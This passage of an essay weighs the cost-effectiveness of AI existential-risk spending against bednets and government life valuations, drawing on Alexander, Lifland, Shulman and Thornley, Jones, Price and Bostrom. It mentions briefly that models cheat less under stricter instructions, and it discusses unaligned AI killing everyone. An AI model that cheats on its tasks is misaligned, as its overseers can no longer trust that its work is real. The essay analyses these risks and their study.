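One way to tell a taste from a conclusion is to ask what people would do if the evidence changed. If a large trial found that bed nets no longer worked because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide, GiveWell would move its money, and few donors would still want to fund nets. If alignment research turned out to speed up dangerous AI, most of its funders would presumably want to stop. But if engineers proved that a network of bunkers would protect humanity better than Mars at a hundredth of the cost, some supporters of settlement would switch to bunkers, and many would still want to go to Mars.

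They would be entitled to want it. People who want a new opera house don't have to show that it will save lives, but they do have to persuade enough donors or voters to pay for it, and the rest of the public may prefer a hospital.

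## Do the priorities survive if future people are left out?

Critics of longtermism mostly object to the weight it gives to people who don't exist yet. Some people who worry about AI answer that their case doesn't depend on future people, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill everyone alive now. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in 2022 in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. If you are under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know".

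Alexander grants that longtermists would sometimes choose differently from thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years. Suppose one project is certain to lift a billion people out of poverty, and another has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each project does as much good for people living now as saving 100 million lives, and only a longtermist has a reason to prefer the second. He thinks such cases are rare, since nobody can be certain of lifting a billion people out of poverty.

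### The sum for eight billion people

A donor can test this reply by comparing spending on AI risk with bednets, which save 250,000 people for $1 billion. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, $1 billion has to lower its probability by 250,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 3 in 100,000, to match bednets. Counting a hundred trillion future people, the required reduction was only 2.5 in a billion, which is 12,500 times smaller.

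How hard that is in practice depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

| Chance of catastrophe from AI | Whose figure | Share of catastrophes that $1 billion must prevent to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption | 3.1% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters' median, for extinction by 2100 | 0.8% |
| 5% | Median of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed | 0.06% |
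| 10% | Ord | 0.03% |

Greaves and MacAskill guess that spending $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of catastrophes. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, as they estimate, that would save 80,000 people alive today, about a third as many as spending the money on bednets. If it is 10%, as Ord estimates, that would save 8 million, or 32 times as many as bednets. So if future people are left out, the choice between bednets and alignment research depends on a probability about which informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred.

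Alexander does the same sum on a smaller scale. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best health charities could save for $30 million. He expects that spending the $30 million on existential risk would buy a much better chance than that. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, replies that this isn't obvious. He estimates that AI safety work saves a present life for $375, compared with $4,500 for health charities such as those that distribute bednets. The $375 comes from Ord's 10% and an old guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland takes this to mean 1% of the existing risk, after thirty years of spending.

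Lifland treats the two as roughly equal despite this apparently large difference, because estimates this weak could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. His figure for preventing engineered pandemics shows how widely such estimates can vary. A published estimate that its authors call conservative works out at $104,167 a life, and he settles on $1,000 by taking the optimistic end of what might be true.

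Readers of his post gave reasons to think that even these figures overstate the case for existential risk work. One pointed out that people now alive have about forty years left on average, so if the catastrophe were equally likely to come at any time in the next century, only about 40% of them would still be alive when it came. Another guessed that once the field has spent its first billion dollars, further money achieves ten to a hundred times less. AI safety funders expect to spend nearly $2 billion in 2026 alone.

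No programme has evidence that it lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000. Researchers have shown that stricter instructions make models cheat less, but nobody knows how much less cheating lowers the chance of everyone dying. In a comment on Lifland's post, Alexander questioned whether such calculations should decide anything. He said that his own longtermism, such as it is, comes down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths", which is a modest version of the longtermist premise his pitch was meant to avoid.

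### What a government would pay

Governments use an easier test than donors do when deciding whether to pay to save lives. A donor looks for the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world, whereas an American agency may spend millions of dollars to save one American. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the agencies' test to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

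They start with Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics over the next century, and add 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people, any given American has a 5/9 chance of dying in it. So each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

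Shulman and Thornley then list measures they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume the package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is more than the package costs.

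Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. But their only support for even a 0.1-point reduction is a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

The evidence is much better for pandemics. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and Covid cost the United States around $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that. They also account for about $300 billion of the package, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley therefore mostly show that the United States should prepare for pandemics.

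Their method can still test AI safety separately. To pass on their most cautious figures, $1 billion of spending must lower the chance of everyone dying this decade by just under 1 in a million, less than a thirtieth of the reduction needed to match bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 1 in 100,000 would pass easily if all the danger fell within the decade, but only just if a tenth of it did. A taxpayer could therefore support alignment research on evidence too weak to justify a donor switching from bednets.

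### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at far larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. Since American agencies value a life at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He then models how much of that is worth spending, given how well the spending works.

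| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
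| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In Jones's model, optimal spending on the baseline assumptions is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is best in 65% of them, and spending nothing is best in 33%, mostly where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1%, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, it would be best to spend nothing.

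These recommendations look too high by Jones's own standard. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, but ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost each person about $134,000. The March 2025 draft seems to include the full effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety on the baseline assumptions, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

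That result would not show that alignment research is a waste of money, because it depends on the guess that spending a full year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. The same guess implies that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million, roughly 80 times less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. Jones had no measurements and chose these numbers to cover a wide range. His back-of-the-envelope argument still holds despite the problem with the model. If a 1% risk of death is real and research can remove a good part of it cheaply, Americans should pay much more than they do.

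### Where the spending stops

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think governments shouldn't act on its strong form. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut Social Security, medical care and parks to fund tiny reductions in risk. Voters would remove such a government from office. With a cost-benefit test, officials know when to stop, because they fund only what is worth its price to the public.

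They also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the best projects pass the test and later ones achieve less. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of spreading this decade and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the chance that it spreads, which would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network then halved the chance that its spread causes a catastrophe, the total risk would fall by only another quarter of a point.

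This explains why returns fall, but not why a strong longtermist should stop. If a hundred trillion future lives are at stake, reducing the risk by the last quarter of a percentage point still saves an expected 250 billion of them. Shulman and Thornley's better reason is political, since a policy that voters reject doesn't lower the risk at all.

The test is hard to pass for projects that help only later generations. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails the test unless people are willing to pay for it out of concern for the future. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists should try to persuade people to do so. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

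A town on Mars is a refuge of this kind, but much more expensive. Even a city of a million would have room for only one in 8,000 of the people alive today, and it probably wouldn't be self-sufficient until most people alive today had died. At the rate SpaceX spent on Starship in early 2026, the $1.65 billion would last less than six months. Without future people, settlement has to rely on investors and those who find it inspiring. Greaves and Tarsney treat settlement as an addition to the standard longtermist case even when future people do count.

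### A low bar for attention

People who can't say whether a risk is 0.1% or 10% may still agree that someone should look into it. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He is criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss present risks instead.

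Price compares the editors to the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its rockets fail, and a NASA official said he was appalled by their advice to wait. Managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers at the agency thought the actual chance was nearer 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

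He concludes that someone who wants society to take the danger seriously only has to show that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to dismiss it has to be extremely sure, and has to allow for the chance of being wrong. Courts set a similarly uneven burden of proof, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. This is a good answer to *Nature*, which lacked the expertise of the computer scientists it was dismissing.

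Price's rule is much less useful for setting a budget. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and bednets could save that many people for about $3 million. The same money would pay a few researchers for several years, which is roughly the right amount to spend on a risk of that size if only present people count. The rule also can't be used to work out whether those researchers would achieve anything.

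Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost any new technology, since someone can always imagine a disaster. He answers that society has to rely on experts to filter out the fanciful cases, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Both points are fair. But he assumes that nothing terrible will happen if AI arrives late, and some people deny this.

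### If AI could save the people alive now

Replying to Alexander's post in 2022, MacAskill warned that people who learned how powerful AI could be, but had no concern for future generations, might decide that the personal benefits were worth the gamble and try to speed it up. Binder (2021) had already found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

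Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the gamble for people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. Suppose people have forty years left on average, and that a superintelligence could develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

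(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only twenty years, the limit would be one in three.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. In his simplest timing model, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%. If the risk shrinks by only a tenth each year, they should launch at 19%, because too many of them would die waiting for anything better.

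Much of the case for caution comes from counting future people. In 2003, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that a one-percentage-point gain in safety was worth a delay of more than ten million years. For people alive now, the same gain is worth a delay of roughly five months in his new model, which assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, it would be worth about 16 months.

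Bostrom's refinements mostly change the timing by months or a few years. People who discount the future or dislike risking their lives should wait longer, while the old and the sick have reason to hurry. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. He therefore advises developers to reach that point quickly and then pause before releasing the system widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into military programmes.

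The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his models imply any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out everyone not yet born to see what follows. The result is a good reason to doubt that only present people's interests matter. Average life expectancy also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

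The 1,400-year lifespan is also at least as speculative as anything in Greaves and MacAskill's table. Nobody has observed medicine that stops ageing, and nobody can test whether a superintelligence would provide it before deciding whether to build one. Someone who leaves out future people because their numbers are too uncertain cannot consistently base the decision on 1,400-year lives.

The conclusions are less extreme under less extreme assumptions. Jones found in an earlier paper that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would lengthen their lives. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, shows that the case for accepting these risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. All of these models support research that makes AI safer, since even people who want superintelligence soon would rather survive it, but the case for slowing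 AI down is much less secure.

### Could the critics accept this?

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch write that they take long-term risks from AI seriously as well as current ones, so they don't object in principle to preventing a catastrophe. They could probably support most of Shulman and Thornley's list. Safer laboratories, research on making AI systems easier to understand, and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons all protect people who can vote on these measures and complain about them. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would partly answer Loi and colleagues' complaint that worrying about extinction costs AI companies nothing.

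Cost-benefit analysis also provides some of the accountability that longtermist donors lack. American agencies publish their figures, and courts have struck down regulations when agencies gave too little attention to costs. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this standard in politics, even in private, partly because the public may fear that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" would impose burdens on it for the sake of the far future. Such a commitment is hard to enforce, but people can much more easily challenge a budget that has to pass a published test.

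Loi and colleagues would still have reason to object to the cost-benefit test, because it allows benefits elsewhere to outweigh a person's rights, which they don't accept. A programme to scan everyone's messages for terrorist plots could pass the test if it prevented enough deaths. Loi and colleagues could ask for human rights to limit what any programme may do, as these rights already limit the police. Shulman and Thornley could agree to this with very little loss to their argument.

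Hupfer's complaint about the world's poorest people is harder to answer. Leaving out future people helps malaria charities when donors compare causes, because it removes the trillions of lives that made bednets look worthless. But the American version of the test counts only American lives, so lives saved in Malawi add nothing to a charity's score.
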